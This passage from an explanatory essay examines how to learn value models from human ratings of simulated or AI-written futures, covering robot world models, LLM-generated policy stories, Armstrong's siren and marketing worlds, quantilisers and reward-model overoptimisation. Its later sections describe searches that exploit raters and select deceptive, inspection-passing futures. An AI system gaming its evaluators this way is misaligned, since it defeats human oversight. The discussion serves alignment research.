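Researchers can measure the loss in robotics because they can carry out the same movement whose result a world model has predicted. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trusting Imagined Futures* for a robot arm in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. They took 384 situations and five possible movements in each, none longer than 0.4 seconds. One of the five was already available as training data for the robot. They ran every movement in the simulator, recorded the video, and scored the result for progress, correct goal, handling, safety and steadiness. A separate video model predicted each result from the starting image and the commands.

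They then trained three versions of a model to predict these scores, each with different information, and had each version choose the movement with the highest predicted score in every situation. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement each version achieved, where 0% means always keeping the existing movement and 100% means always picking the best one.

| What the scoring model receives | Picked the best of five | Picked something worse than the existing movement | Share of possible improvement |
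|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image, instruction and commands | 30.0% | 233 of 384 | 19% |
| The same, plus imagined video | 33.1% | 219 of 384 | 37% |
| The same, plus recorded video | 50.5% | 165 of 384 | 68% |

Imagined video was better than no video, but recorded video was far better than either. Even with recordings, the model missed the best movement about half the time, so some of the errors come from how it judges the videos. The recordings themselves came from a physics simulator. Kong and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot, but only with recorded video, so that test can't show how well imagined video matches reality.

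When the scoring model relied on imagined video, it replaced the existing movement in 310 situations. In 219 of them the replacement was worse, and the model chose it because it scored it too highly. The average still rose slightly because the good replacements gained more in total than the bad ones lost.

Kong and colleagues trained a second model, an auditor, to recognise movements that look good in imagination but turn out badly. They accepted a replacement only if it had a clear lead in imagined score and the auditor rated the risk as low. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse. A robot trained on the resulting selection completed 76.25% of its tasks, compared with 74.23% when selection used only the highest imagined score and 73.25% with the existing movements. The auditor learned from cases in which the researchers had both the imagined and the recorded outcome.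 A developer couldn't train an auditor this way for a society that has never existed, because there would be no recorded outcomes.

The mistakes can also be biased in one direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier robot world models tended to show a task completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. It reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and left almost no bias. If a simulator of societies were similarly biased towards success, raters would see too few failures, and keeping the adviser's words out of the simulator's input wouldn't help.

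Comparisons can be more reliable when they average over many simulations. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight robot control programs in a video world model for 4,186 attempts of 30 seconds each. A language model scored the videos, giving partial credit for progress made before the simulation went wrong, for instance when an object vanished. The average scores correlated almost perfectly with the programs' real-world results (0.989), and the agreement improved as the number of attempts grew.

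The two robot results are compatible. Each control program's score averages roughly 500 attempts, so scattered errors largely cancel out, whereas Kong and colleagues had to choose among five brief movements using one simulated video of each. Fitting a value model to thousands of judgments of simulated futures would give a developer some of the benefit of averaging, but using the simulator to find the single best plan would not. No amount of averaging would remove a consistent bias like the one in the earlier robot models.

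### Waiting for the real outcome

Liang and colleagues chose simulation because exposing people to real consequences is costly and can be unethical. For some questions, though, the real outcome becomes known anyway. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to forecast news events, using what happened as the only feedback. The model receives news published up to a certain date and gives the probability of an event. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so it is penalized heavily when it is confident and wrong. Developers use the same measure to fit a value model to raters' choices.

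A second model with access to later news determines what happened without seeing the forecast, so the forecaster can't influence the verdict. Hindsight simulation has the same protection. The training set had 5,120 yes-or-no questions, with outcomes days to weeks away. All the events happened after the model's original training data ended but before this training, so the researchers didn't have to wait for them.

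On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The original model was hardly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often events happened roughly halved, and the model overtook one from the same family with about seven times as many parameters.

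Learning from outcomes is still slow and noisy. A 90% forecast can be sensible even if the event doesn't happen, and Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding outcomes alone may teach a model to repeat how often such events usually occur. They also describe FutureWorld, a system that forecasts open questions and receives its reward when they resolve. Most such training concerns a single forecast on a single date, and *AlphaBet* (2026) extends it to agents that revisit a question as news comes in.

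None of this supplies a value model, because a resolved event shows what happened and people still have to say whether it was good. But real outcomes could improve the simulator that shows raters the consequences. A developer could train it on thousands of resolved events, check its forecasts against later ones, and then have it describe futures for people to judge. The checks would cover only the kinds of events that appear in the news within a few weeks. For the machine-run town, the simulator would again be extrapolating, and developers could get a real outcome only by building the town.

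## Futures written by GPT-4 and rated by the public

In hindsight training, the simulated outcome was a bare fact about a purchase. A language model can also write a future as a story in seconds. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about the harm AI could do to the news. They paid members of the public to rate the stories, hoping to give lawmakers a cheap way to compare possible laws before paying for a trial. By 2026 the group was searching through combinations of policies, using a second model in place of the public.

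### One story, with and without a law

The first prompt was to write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, that showed a particular harm from AI-generated news without naming the harm, resolving it or letting the characters reflect on it. The second prompt contained the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to disclose certain AI-generated content, and instructions to rewrite the story as if that law were in force. The rule against resolving the harm still applied, so the law could reduce the harm but wasn't supposed to end it.

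In one story a young journalist called Emily notices that her employer's AI reporter keeps publishing good news she knows to be false. It announces record low unemployment while her brother can't find work. In the rewritten version the articles carry the label "AI-generated", and Emily trusts them at first because she believes a person has reviewed anything with that label. This is nearly the opposite of the law, since Article 50 lets publishers leave out the disclosure if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A rater who didn't know the law couldn't have spotted the mistake.

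In another pair, a reader called Mary is trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, the labels prompt her to look for articles by human authors, which leaves her in charge of her own opinions. Raters gave the original 4.67 out of 5 for severity and the rewritten version two points less. But GPT-4 decided that the labels would work on Mary, and the raters only judged how bad things were in each version. Barnett and colleagues leave it to future work to have policy experts check whether the described effects are plausible.

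### The ratings

The researchers recruited 249 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They dropped 15 who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether the participant could live on sunlight like a plant. Each of the remaining 234 rated three pairs, so six people judged each of the 117 pairs. The ratings cost about $760, or $3.25 a person.

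Raters scored every story from 1 to 5 on four questions: how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people such harm could affect (magnitude), and how specific the risk was to vulnerable groups.

| | Original story | Rewritten with the law | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 | −0.38 |
| Magnitude | 3.79 | 3.56 | −0.23 |
| Specificity to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | 2.93 | −0.13 |
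| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 | −0.03 |

Severity fell in 40% of cases. It fell most for copyright problems (0.89), and clearly for harms to people's autonomy, jobs and politics. It did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. Media fatigue was rated slightly worse under the law, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to process, though a difference of 0.22 on three stories could easily be chance.

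Half of each pair's raters read the rewritten version first, and a statistical test showed no order effect. However, raters knew that the second text was a rewritten version of the first, and the study had no control in which GPT-4 rewrote a story without adding a new law. Some of the 0.38 may therefore come from the rewriting itself.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) described two futures for 2050 to American parents, one with strong climate policy and one without. Some parents read a formal report. Others read the same content as a letter written by GPT-4 in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or of their own child in 2050, with the child's real name. Compared with the report, the letters made the good future seem better and the bad one seem worse. They also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point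 scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Support for climate policy and donations to a charity did not change detectably.

A value model fitted to answers about the letters would therefore score the two futures further apart than one fitted to answers about the report, even though the facts were the same. These results are exploratory and cover only the 1,654 parents who read both futures. Of these, 659 read the report, but only 515 and 480 read the two letters. If the groups started at equal size, many more parents quit reading the letters than the report, and those who finished the letters may have been unusual.

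### What GPT-4 left out

Before generating the rated stories, Barnett and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a general theme, such as well-being, and had it write ten stories for each of ten themes. They compared the results with a list of 50 specific harms that Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger had compiled from stories written by a varied group of people.

| Theme | What GPT-4 mostly wrote about | What it never wrote about |
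|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Mental harm (9 of 10 stories) | Physical harm |
| Autonomy | Machines acting on their own (10 of 10) | People losing their bearings |
| Social cohesion | Polarisation and social divides (9 of 10 each) | Discrimination |
| Security | Hacking (6 of 10) | Other cybersecurity problems |
| Legal rights | Privacy, which was not on the list for this theme | Copyright, freedom of expression, lack of regulation |

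Anyone who read only the ten stories about well-being would have found them plausible and had no reason to think of injuries. The omission was noticeable only because people had already written a list that included injuries.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for three stories about each of the 50 harms, naming the harm each time, and two researchers checked every story. GPT-4 succeeded on 39 of the harms. When asked for stories about physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. For abstract harms, such as news systems that can't explain themselves, it tended to write about misinformation. It also failed on discrimination, which the researchers suspect is because it was trained to avoid offensive text. If so, that training hindered it on one of the harms a public consultation would most need to cover.

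Machines acting on their own appeared in all ten general stories about autonomy, but GPT-4 failed to write suitable stories when asked for that harm by name. It wrote suitable stories about copyright when asked, but left the subject out of the general ones. Coverage evidently depends on the request as well as the model, so a developer has to check it by comparing the output with a list of harms from another source. The human list may also have gaps, and comparing it with GPT-4's stories might not reveal them.

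GPT-4 is several generations old, but newer evidence also suggests that language models write less varied text than people do. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) used human writing to map the range of things people say about a topic. Samples from language models covered less of that range than human samples of the same size, and they clustered near its centre. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave models writing prompts from an online forum where people had posted their own stories. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did, across model families and sizes, so using several models would add less variety than one might hope.

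AI-generated futures can leave out political change. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) contrasts the hopes of Iranian schoolgirls with AI-generated pictures of the future, in which technology advances but existing political norms stay the same. A generator with this tendency might add delivery drones to a future town but leave its council unchanged. It would then never produce a town run by machines.

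Stories can also help people think of missing outcomes themselves. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), 45 people considered the possible benefits and harms of medical AI systems, and those who worked with speculative stories named a wider range of both. Before collecting ratings, a developer could ask readers what else might happen and add their answers to the queries.

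### From one law to four million combinations

In a follow-up, *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had people read stories about ten of the harms from the same GPT-4 set and say who should do what to prevent them. The researchers merged similar answers and removed those that could not become policy, which left 228 proposals, such as schools teaching students about the harms of AI. Other participants then rated how far they agreed with each proposal and how urgent it was.

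The researchers chose GPT-4's stories over human ones because people tend to mix several harms into one story, which makes it harder to get answers about a single harm. This is reasonable for a survey, but real harms may also occur together. In their next paper, the researchers acknowledge that people might propose more original measures after reading the more complicated human stories.

That paper is Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. It concentrates on political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news, with three of the 2024 stories for each. For manipulation the public had proposed 31 measures. A government could adopt any combination of them, so the researchers had a model rewrite the stories as if a given combination were law, and scored the combination by

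$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

M is the predicted reduction in harm, averaged over the three stories, with severity counting for 65% and magnitude for 35%. C is the total cost of the measures, as judged by the four researchers, and D is the average rating the public gave the measures in 2025. A policymaker can set the weights α, β and γ to decide how much each part matters. The researchers put the parts on a common scale before adding them.

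Only M requires new judgments of stories, and this is where the cost gets out of hand. Of the 31 measures, 22 were feasible in the researchers' view, which makes 2²² or about 4.2 million combinations. In the same study, people received $3 for rating six stories, or 50 cents a story. With three stories per combination and six raters per story, as in 2024, rating everything would cost

$$2^{22} \times 3 \times 6 \times \$0.50 \approx \$38 \text{ million}$$

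It would also take people about 2.3 million hours, at the pace these raters worked.

Nobody would need to rate every combination, because a search can ignore most of them. Barnett and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. For manipulation, it starts by scoring 201 random combinations. It then picks pairs, favouring those with high scores, swaps parts of their lists of measures, and occasionally adds or drops a measure at random. The three best combinations always carry over to the next round, and the algorithm stops when it no longer finds a better one.

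Paying six people to read each story would have cost about $1,800 in the first round alone. The researchers would also have had to recruit raters again for every later round, because each round depends on the scores from the one before. They therefore replaced the raters with a language model. A complete run, with a model doing both the rewriting and the rating, cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days.

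### Imitating people who disagree

The model first had to learn to predict the ratings of people who hardly agreed with one another. The 2024 ratings had an average inter-rater reliability of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual interpretation, only about 7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the stories. The rest came from differences between raters, including how they used the scale, and from chance. The stories were also similar, all short, gloomy and about the news, which lowers the figure.

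Averaging helps, and a standard formula from the theory of testing says by how much. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.07, the average of six raters has a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect predictor of the whole public's views would correlate at most √0.31 ≈ 0.56 with the six-person averages. With 36 raters, the reliability rises to 0.73 and the maximum correlation to about 0.85. The $38 million estimate was therefore optimistic, since it assumed only six raters per story. With 36, the cost would be about $226 million.

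Barnett and colleagues collected more ratings, but only for the 18 existing stories on their three harms. They recruited 109 people, for about 36 ratings per story, and kept these stories as a test. They used the 2024 ratings to refine a prompt for o3-mini, another OpenAI model. The prompt has the model act as a panel of five judges, including a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen with children and a professor of communication. The researchers could combine the scores of whichever judges best matched the human averages.

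On the test stories, the model's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are respectable given the ceiling, which also explains why the model did better on the test than on the 2024 ratings. But there were only 18 test stories, so by the usual calculation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9 for severity and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for plausibility.

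The correlations show whether the model gives high scores to the stories that people find severe. The search, however, depends on the change in score between a story and its rewritten version, and a model could score stories well but judge these changes poorly. For people, changes are easier to measure than scores, because a tendency to find everything severe affects both versions and cancels out. The researchers compared the model's changes with those of two Claude models from Anthropic and found no significant difference, but this shows only agreement among models.

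In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models reproduced several of the patterns in people's average ratings, but the paper concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect. According to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues found that survey answers generated by models can match broad averages while varying too little and changing with the prompt. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), in which language models play Canadian adults assessing their country's AI strategy, likewise treats the method as exploratory and not a replacement for public consultation.

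The prompt instructs the judges to count a safeguard only if it changes outcomes, and it describes subtle or ignored disclosures as weak. The human raters received only short definitions of each term. The added guidance may well be sensible, but it makes the score of a policy that relies on labels depend partly on the researchers' opinion of labels.

The plausibility check has a similar problem. The search discards a combination if its stories score below 3 for plausibility, but the prompt tells the judges to give exactly 3 when they can't tell. Fewer than one combination in a thousand failed. Models may also be lenient judges of such stories. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote 8,356 short scenarios about what could go wrong when AI agents take on particular work tasks. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450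 scenarios about their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 on average, while a model from a different family rated the full set at 4.81.

The model predicts only the average rating for each story, so it doesn't capture how much people disagreed. It also predicted that average less accurately for stories people disagreed about more. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, but a group making up about 12% of the 109 people would have only 13 members, so the study could have detected only a large difference for a group of that size. Low reliability can mean that people rated carelessly or that they care about different things. The second would be the important finding for a value model, and a single average score hides it.

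### What the search chose

The results depended heavily on the weights. These are averages over the three harms:

| What counted | Measures chosen | Predicted fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm reduction | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Mostly the public's ratings of the measures | 2 | 1.19 |

The lists are short partly because of the formula. Each extra measure adds to the total cost, while the public's rating is an average, which falls if the new measure is less popular than the others. With equal weights, the only measure selected against political manipulation was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data.

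When the search optimized only for the predicted reduction in harm, one solution for sensational news combined 12 of the 26 possible measures, including 4 that the researchers had judged unworkable. One of those 4 would have made it illegal to use AI to misrepresent facts, which conflicts with freedom of speech. When the search ignored cost, two thirds of runs produced a solution with at least one unworkable measure.

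About a third of the measures on the list for sensational news were unworkable, so the search chose unworkable measures about as often as a random draw would have. It had no information that could have steered it away from them. A story in which misrepresenting facts is illegal leaves out the courts that would strike the law down, so a person or model rating the story's severity is rating a world that can't come about.

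The researchers also ruled out having social media companies label every AI-generated post, because they judged it technically impossible. Public raters had missed a similar problem. Reliable labels of much the same kind had changed the outcome for Mary in 2024, and people had rated the stories with labels about as plausible as those without.

The predicted improvements also look large. In 2024, people judged that the transparency law reduced severity by 0.67 for manipulation and 0.56 for unemployment, while the model predicted an average reduction of 1.28 from one or two measures. The measures may be better, but a search for the highest score also tends to pick out combinations that the model overrates. In addition, o3-mini rated both the original stories, which GPT-4 had written, and the new versions, which it had written itself. Barnett and colleagues argue that if o3-mini favoured its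 own writing, every combination would benefit equally and the ranking would stay the same. That argument supports the ranking, but such a bias would still exaggerate the size of the improvement.

One rewritten story shows how a score could improve when little else does. In the original, a journalist called Jenna has lost her job to AI and sits in her kitchen with an unopened newspaper. The new version assumes that publishers must limit their use of AI and strengthen the human element in journalism. The paper now has a warm, handwritten headline and Jenna enjoys reading it, but she still doesn't have her job. A reader might well find this story less severe because its tone is gentler. The prompt tells the judges to ignore prose style, but nobody has checked whether they do.

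Barnett and colleagues present the method as support for policymakers and reject using simulated opinion without human data. They suggest that experts first remove the unworkable measures, the algorithm then searches with harm reduction as its only criterion, experts estimate the cost of the results, and the public votes on the measures that remain. This division of labour is close to the one in the subtitle of Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues' *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), "AI Agents for Breadth, Experts for Judgment".

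Under that plan, the public would vote on a list of measures, but nobody would have rated the winning stories. Having 36 people read and rate the three stories for one winning combination would cost $54, less than the cheapest run of the search that found it.

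## When the best-rated future is a bad one: Armstrong's argument against unlimited search

The search through AI policies in the previous section tended to favour combinations that its model rater overrated. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this problem would be far worse for a system that could search all possible futures, and that more careful raters would not remove it.

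A proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prompted Armstrong's argument. The proposal uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving a machine a procedure for working out what is good instead of a list of good things. The essay *Indirect decision theory* takes this approach, defining the utility of a world as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) states a goal of this kind precisely. Christiano didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. Armstrong asked what a system would find if it searched for the world that people would rate highest.

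### Worlds made to pass

Armstrong starts with a malicious AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who inspect each one and decide whether to make it real. The AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but contains terrible suffering where the inspectors don't look.

He then removes the AI. A siren world is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible worlds would come across it. The search would also find marketing worlds, which contain no hidden evil. A marketing world is simply the one that appeals most to the inspectors. Everything that affects their verdict is as favourable as possible, and the rest may be terrible. The argument has four steps:

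1. People inspect a future using criteria much simpler than the future itself.
2. Some bad futures therefore pass the inspection as well as any good one, or better.
3. A wide enough search for the future that passes best will reach them.
4. Looking as good as possible conflicts with being good, so the winner is probably bad.

It is hard to dispute that the criteria are simpler. Unlike Russell's complete films, any real description omits almost all of a future, and whatever it omits could change without affecting the verdict. Extra checks don't solve this, because if a future has to pass a summary score, an automated test and then a human inspection, the search selects for whatever passes all three.

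Some readers doubted that anyone could run such a search, since nobody can simulate whole worlds. But raters judge descriptions, and a computer can search through those with little computation, as the policy search did. Christiano objected that his proposal used exhaustive search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to find good worlds. He also saw no reason to make a search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Armstrong's argument is a good reason to adopt that limit as a design rule.

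### Are deceptive futures rare?

Armstrong concedes that good futures may outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world must both contain suffering and hide it, while a happy world only needs to be happy. A forum user, damiensnyder, had doubted Armstrong's argument for much the same reason before coming across a suggested test, which is to find the image that an image classifier scores as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat. With ordinary classifiers, such searches have often produced patterns that no person would call a cat, although the classifiers had learned from photographs and nobody had built them to be fooled.

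The rarity of siren worlds also helps only if futures are picked at random. If a billion good futures score 9 and one siren world scores 10, a search for the highest score returns the siren world.

Bad futures that look good may not be rare, either. One reader pointed out that a world run by an AI whose makers got its values slightly wrong might look excellent to an inspector. Such worlds could well be more common than those where the makers got everything right.

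### Must looking good and being good compete?

Another reader objected that the argument depends on a trade-off between the wants people check for and the wants they don't, and that sometimes there is no trade-off. For example, someone who asks only for a low abortion rate would probably also get low rates of sexually transmitted disease, because the two have some of the same causes.

Armstrong compares two powerful systems, each trying to score highly on the same scale. One looks after people who live as they like, and the other controls puppets that do whatever the scale rewards. The second can score at least as well on any scale that inspectors can apply from outside.

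The philosopher Sven Neth examines the trade-off more exactly in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, a world is a list of good features, resources are limited, and the proxy (the score the system maximises) counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If any of those features were higher, the system could raise the score further by moving resources away from it.

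This doesn't always make things worse. In the examples below, which follow Neth's, x is happiness and y is beauty, and neither can fall below 0.

| True value | Proxy | Limit on resources | Start (x, y) | End (x, y) | True value, start to end | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x | 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 | (3, 3) | (4.25, 0) | 6 → 4.25 | 6.64 |
| x + y | x | 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 | (2, 2) | (4.25, 0) | 4 → 4.25 | 6.64 |
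| x + 2y | y | x + y ≤ 5 | (2, 2) | (0, 5) | 6 → 10 | 10 |

In the first two rows the search ends in the same place, and whether it does harm depends on how good things were at the start. In the third row, the ignored feature matters so little that the best possible world has none of it. So the best-looking future differs from the best one when resources are limited and the best attainable future includes something nobody checks for. Both conditions hold for the machine-run town. Meetings and elections take time and money that could go towards contentment, so a search that scores only contentment would leave the residents with no say.

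The present world probably resembles the first row more than the second. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the value people get if no AI agent acts with the value they would get from events unrelated to their preferences. The unrelated events are typically far worse, because people have already changed the world to suit themselves. The paper defines a catastrophe as something that undoes those gains.

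### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies all limit the search. The simplest is to define an acceptable world, one that people would call "pretty cool", and choose at random among the worlds that qualify. An unlimited search selects siren and marketing worlds only because they score highest. He expects acceptable worlds to greatly outnumber them, so a random choice would probably avoid them.

Another remedy is to take the best of a small sample. A thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a siren or marketing world, but Armstrong concedes that they are also very unlikely to include a good one, which might take a trillion. As the sample grows, its best world improves and the risk of a marketing world rises with it. In a reply to a reader he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world:

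| Worlds searched | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of finding a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 10% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁰¹ | 99.995% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹²¹ | almost certain | 99.995% |

The range of safe sample sizes is wide only because Armstrong assumed that marketing worlds are far rarer than acceptable ones. If they were equally common, no sample size would be safe. A reader suggested stopping at the first world that seems acceptable, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With his proportions, the chance that this world is a siren or marketing world is about 1 in 10²⁰, however long the search takes.

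The last remedy restricts the search to realistic worlds. Suppose humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular company or switch on a particular AI system. These lead to 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible futures. A set that small probably won't include a marketing world, as long as none of the AI systems is itself searching for worlds that pass inspection. But because the decisions matter, the set is much more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million worlds chosen at random.

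A reader found a gap in the argument for accepting any good-enough world. If a world's appeal has nothing to do with its hidden qualities, the most appealing acceptable world is on average no worse than a random one. Choosing at random helps only if the typical acceptable world is better than the most appealing one. The reader suggested that Armstrong was implicitly choosing among plausible worlds. People act to bring about what they want, so plausible worlds already reflect many preferences that nobody wrote into the criteria. This seems right, and it explains why the 25 decisions are the most convincing remedy.

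### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, turned this into a formal method, the quantiliser, in a 2016 workshop paper. According to MIRI's 2015 announcement, *New paper*, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

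Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, and the ten highest-scoring plans are disasters. The person picks a disaster once in 100,000 tries on average, and a maximiser picks one every time. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1%, or 10,000 plans, picks a disaster once in 1,000 tries on average, a hundred times as often as the person.

Taylor proved that this factor is a general limit. A quantiliser using the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one using the top 10% has at most 10 times, however harmful each action is, because no action becomes more than 100 or 10 times as likely as before. An agent satisfied with any good-enough result might hand the job to a maximiser, but a quantiliser has little reason to do so if the base distribution makes that a bizarre choice.

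The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour carries a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe, sampling from the top 1% could raise it to one in 10,000. MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, partly because the factors multiply, so a harmful sequence of three choices could become up to a million times as likely. For futures, someone also has to specify the ordinary distribution. A language model that writes futures could supply one, but it could have the same omissions that GPT-4 showed when it wrote about AI and the news.

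### How reward models fail under pressure

Armstrong had no data, but researchers have since measured what happens when a system searches hard for a value model's highest scores. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these to pick the best of n chatbot answers or to train the chatbot.

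The true score rose at first and then fell, even though the small model's own score kept rising. For picking the best of n answers, the researchers fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where R is the gain in true score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β. The fall can be slow. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, the formula would put the point where all the gain is lost at the best of about 5 million. The researchers chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

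Gao and colleagues consider two possible causes of the fall in the true score. If the reward model's errors are random noise of the simplest kind, a search partly selects for lucky errors but never lowers the true score. They attribute most of the fall to the other cause, a pattern that holds in the training data but not beyond it. For example, a model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to some length. V₁ makes the same kind of error about contentment. Penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its original version had only the same effect as stopping early.

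More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in true quality among candidates, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all candidates that are relevant to a given request. When p = 1, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Doubling the 3.8σ limit would take about a trillion comparisons.

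They tested how the best true score grows with M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per request. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in that score, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, but a straight line fitted much worse.

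Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM). In a best-of-n search, the number of candidates should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Taken literally, Armstrong's 33 million futures would need something like ten million comparisons. The model treats the candidates as independent, so a comparison gives no information about futures that nobody compared. If a few features explain most of what people value, far fewer comparisons would be enough, as when economists scored 3,125 health states from about 100 of them.

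The closest formal version of Armstrong's argument has the same weakness. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains a huge amount of information about what people want. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome with a probability of at most one in a million. The score must contain about 4 million bits. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least about 4 million choices.

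The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that such grouping is unlikely to help much. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, and a suitably limited search can do better than either that or full optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

### From chatbot answers to futures

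Over-optimisation curves measure how far a value model departs from its rater, but Armstrong worried that the rater's own verdict could be wrong. That error can't appear in either set of experiments, because the gold model's verdict on an answer is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, and add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

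The shop chatbot from the section on hindsight simulation is closer to a marketing world. After training on immediate feedback, it left its simulated customers almost perfectly satisfied with purchases that mostly didn't meet their needs. A value model fitted to judgments of described futures would have both kinds of error.

Collecting new judgments during the search fixes errors in the learned score, but not errors in the raters' own judgment. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with fresh feedback in each, raises the true score by an amount proportional to log k. ReQueST's queries about the highest-scoring behaviour work the same way. Raters can correct a score they can see is too high, but they will confirm a marketing world's high score.

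The experiments may also exaggerate or understate the danger for described futures, depending on where the candidates come from. The best-of-n tests chose only among answers that a language model would ordinarily give, and the worst of these was just a poor answer. A search among a few thousand futures written by a language model is similarly protected, because it stays close to what people have already imagined. A system that uses the value model to plan its own actions can go well beyond what people have imagined, and the curves are little help in predicting how quickly its results would get worse.

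## Wording, order and comparison: surveys on human extinction and the experience machine

Surveys about extreme futures suggest that people's verdicts depend on how the question is asked, whereas research on over-optimisation treats the rater's verdict as a fixed target for a value model. When researchers ask the public how bad human extinction would be, or whether a person should spend their life in a perfect simulation, the share giving a particular answer can triple from one version of the question to the next.

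### Three catastrophes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which gap is larger. He expected most people to choose the gap between peace and the first war. He chose the gap between the two wars, because only the second prevents everything humanity might still do.

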